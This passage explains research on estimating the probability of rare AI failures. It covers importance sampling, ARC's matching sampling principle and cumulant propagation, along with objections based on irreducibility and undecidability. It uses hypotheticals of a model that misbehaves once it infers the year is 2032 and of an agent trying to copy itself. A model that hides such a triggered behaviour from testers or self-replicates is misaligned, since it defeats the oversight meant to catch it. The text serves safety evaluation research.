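Low probability estimation tries to measure such rates with far fewer runs. This matters because a rare failure can become common when the inputs change. Hilton (2025, *Low probability estimation*) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it works out that the year is 2032. Testers could write fake newspaper articles from 2032, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies. Instead, they could randomise the details they can't predict, such as the president's name, so that at least a few versions would be convincing. They would then need to detect a small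 chance of failure across all the versions, without having to find a convincing one.

A model's structure could make it possible to estimate the chance of misbehaviour too rare to find by sampling. Suppose a model misbehaves only when three neurons are active together, and each is active on one input in a million. If the three are independent, the chance of misbehaviour is 10⁻¹⁸. Researchers could estimate this from roughly three million samples, enough to measure how often each neuron is active. But if the same inputs always activate all three, the chance is one in a million, a trillion times higher. Researchers therefore need to understand how the neurons are related before they can calculate the chance of misbehaviour.

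### Rare outputs in small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several methods of estimating how often a chosen token would be a model's top prediction on random inputs. The models were transformers with one, two and four layers, and the inputs were built from lists of tokens, such as Spanish words or pieces of computer code. The researchers ran the model about 4.3 billion times to find the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each method could use the model only 65,536 times.

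The most successful method was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution q, where the event is more common, and corrects for the change:

P(event) = E_q[(p(x)/q(x)) · 1(event)]

Here p(x) is the original probability of input x, q(x) is its new probability, and 1(event) is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model fails exactly when a prompt contains a certain word, which appears in one prompt in a million. A tester who puts the word in half the prompts would see about 500 failures in 1,000 runs. Each counts as two millionths of a failure, so the estimate is 500 × 0.000002 / 1,000, or one in a million.

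The tester must first find which inputs make the event more likely. Wu and Hilton searched for them using the model's gradients. This search can fail if the trigger is hard to find, as in Hilton's example of the year 2032.

Wu and Hilton's other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't require an example of the event. The best version splits each final activation into two uncorrelated parts, then combines the first part from one input with the second part from another. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, and a sorting method avoids checking them one at a time. The approach was more accurate than ordinary sampling but less accurate than importance sampling. It also assumes that the two parts are independent, though uncorrelated parts may still be dependent.

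To score the estimates, Wu and Hilton used

D(p, q) = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

where p is now the true probability and q the estimate. An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high gets 1.4. Ordinary squared error would barely distinguish between estimates of one in a billion and zero.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another family of scores and a method that breaks a rare event into easier steps. For example, if one input in ten reaches the first of nine warning levels, and one in ten of the inputs at each level reaches the next, the probability of reaching the ninth is one in a billion. Researchers can estimate each step from a modest number of samples if they can generate enough inputs that reach the previous level.

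### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that includes Hilton and several of his co-authors, wants a more general way to calculate average behaviour. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets out a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Let M be an architecture with weights θ, and divide its input into a context c and a remainder x. The conjecture is that every architecture has an estimator G, and that every setting of θ has an explanation π whose length is at most proportional to that of θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

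1. G runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²).
2. E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
3. G is mechanistic.

The first condition gives the estimator roughly as much time as 1/ε² runs of the network, or about 10,000 runs if ε is 0.01. The second condition requires its squared error to be, on average, no larger than that of an estimate made by sampling that many runs. The estimator must handle many different contexts because otherwise the explanation could simply state the network's average output. A short explanation has no room to list the answers for all of them.

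The centre has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the basic rule is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs, and a rough calculation gives an average output of 0. Someone then tries 100 inputs, and the output is 1 each time. A sampling method would now estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation would give 100/1,024, or about 0.1, because it would keep the estimate of 0 for the other 924 inputs. If the output is always 1, the estimator needs an explanation of why in order to reach the right average without testing every input.

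Unlike most circuit research, the centre does not aim for an explanation that makes sense to people. The explanation may be as large as the network and just as hard to read, since only the estimator uses it.

An estimator that only matched sampling would still be slow for rare events. If an event has probability p, the variance is about p, so the permitted squared error is ε²p. For the typical error to be no larger than p, ε² must be at most p. Estimating a probability of one in a billion would therefore take as long as a billion runs. The centre hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will greatly outperform sampling on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

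### Calculating an average without running the network

The centre has achieved this for one kind of network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. The weights were random, as they are before training, and the inputs followed a standard bell curve.

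A single neuron shows the idea. Suppose it computes ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum inside the ReLU also follows a bell curve, with mean 0, variance 3² + 4² = 25 and standard deviation 5. The average of its ReLU is

5/√(2π) ≈ 1.995

This takes a few steps of arithmetic and no samples. Getting within about 0.01 of the answer by sampling would take around 85,000 runs.

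Later layers are harder because their inputs are no longer independent and don't follow an exact bell curve. The method, cumulant propagation, therefore passes a summary of the activations' distribution from layer to layer. The first cumulants are the averages. The second are the variances and covariances, which describe how activations vary individually and in pairs. Higher cumulants measure departures from a bell curve. If the method tracks cumulants up to order K, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n (the number of neurons in a layer) grows, but a higher K takes more computation.

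Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error, their best algorithm needs time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments mostly used ReLU. With layers 256 neurons wide, the method outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight layers, it did worse than sampling when K reached 4.

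These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current software often takes longer to run than sampling because the researchers did not optimise it. The theorem bounds only the average error over random networks, so the error on a particular network could be larger.

The advantage was greatest for rare events. The method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 to within 30%, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs, which would usually contain no such event. It kept beating the alternatives down to probabilities nearly a hundred times lower.

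Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random one 16 neurons wide. They reduced the calculated error instead of the error on examples. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. Such training might one day reduce the chance of a dangerous event that never appears among the training examples.

### What is missing for trained networks

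Training can create patterns that the current method doesn't track. Suppose two activations are independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a third always equals their product. No pair is correlated, so a method that tracks only averages and covariances will estimate the average product of all three as 0, when it is actually 1. Tracking every group of three would correct this, but 10,000 activations form more than 160 billion such groups.

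The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proposes giving the estimator "advice" about which patterns to track. The advice would start empty and change with each training step. The centre compares this to a proof by induction, with the random network as the base case and the update to the advice as the inductive step. Its researchers have made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the output weights are trained.

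*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, describes the rest of the plan, which is to use the estimator to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure and then train the model to reduce that probability. According to the account, nobody at the centre fully understands even one non-trivial example of how to turn a network's structure into advice.

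The plan also needs a mathematical description of the inputs. No formula describes what people will ask a chatbot, so the centre would learn a description from real examples. It considers such sampling acceptable because training may shape a model to look good to its testers, but nothing comparable shapes the questions people ask. Someone must also define a catastrophe precisely enough to calculate its probability, a difficulty that verification tools share.

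### Is it quickest to run the system?

Some people doubt that these methods can work for very complex systems. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent in an environment may be to run it there. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without following every moment in between. Ecologists often have no such shortcut for an ecosystem, because many species interact and change one another's surroundings. A system is computationally irreducible if no simpler calculation can replace its intermediate steps, and the essay argues that advanced AI agents will probably be irreducible too.

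The essay concedes that coarse models may still make reliable predictions. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, and ecologists may be able to predict which species a forest will contain but not which tree will fill a particular gap. A commenter on the essay points out that knowing roughly how AlphaZero works is enough to predict that it will win at chess, even though predicting its moves requires running it. Safety questions may be similarly coarse, such as whether an agent will ever try to copy itself.

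The essay argues by analogy with biology, so it doesn't show that any particular network is irreducible. Some shortcuts do exist. The straight-line bounds covered infinitely many inputs without running the tiny network on any of them, and cumulant propagation calculated an average with less computation than sampling.

Irreducibility alone would not refute the matching sampling principle, which concerns averages over many inputs and allows the estimator as much time as running the network 1/ε² times. But the centre's larger hope depends on doing much better than sampling. If a trained network's rare failures had no structure that an estimator could exploit, calculating their probability might take as long as running the network until they appeared.

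### What undecidability rules out

A second objection is that the theory of computation seems to rule out proving what an AI system will do. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem later extended this to every non-trivial question about what programs compute.

Any precise question about what a finite network outputs in a single run is decidable if the input has a maximum length. The network always stops after a fixed number of steps, and there are only finitely many inputs, so a program can answer the question by trying them all, as Gross and colleagues did with 16.8 million sequences. The same method would work in principle for a language model, but it would take far too long.

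Agents are a harder case because they repeatedly run a network and store the results. With unlimited time and storage, an agent could carry out any computation, and no general method could correctly decide for each such agent whether it will eventually delete a certain file. A limit on steps and storage makes the question decidable again. Even without limits, undecidability rules out only a method that works for every program, so an engineer can still prove that some particular programs never delete anything, such as one that only prints "hello".

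The matching sampling principle avoids the problem in a similar way. The Alignment Research Center applies it to arbitrary programs by stopping each one after a million steps, so the average output always exists and sampling can estimate it. Turing's result doesn't show that a mechanistic estimator must do worse than sampling.

Cryptography poses a more serious difficulty, because it concerns finite programs and realistic amounts of time. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that, in any practical amount of time, a reader could learn nothing more from its code than from its outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights in this way, a useful explanation might exist but be impossible to find. Ordinary training doesn't deliberately scramble a network, so the worst case may not arise. Still, this is one reason the Alignment Research Center wants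 to build its explanation during training, while the network's structure is forming. An outside auditor who received only the finished weights would have no record of how that structure formed.
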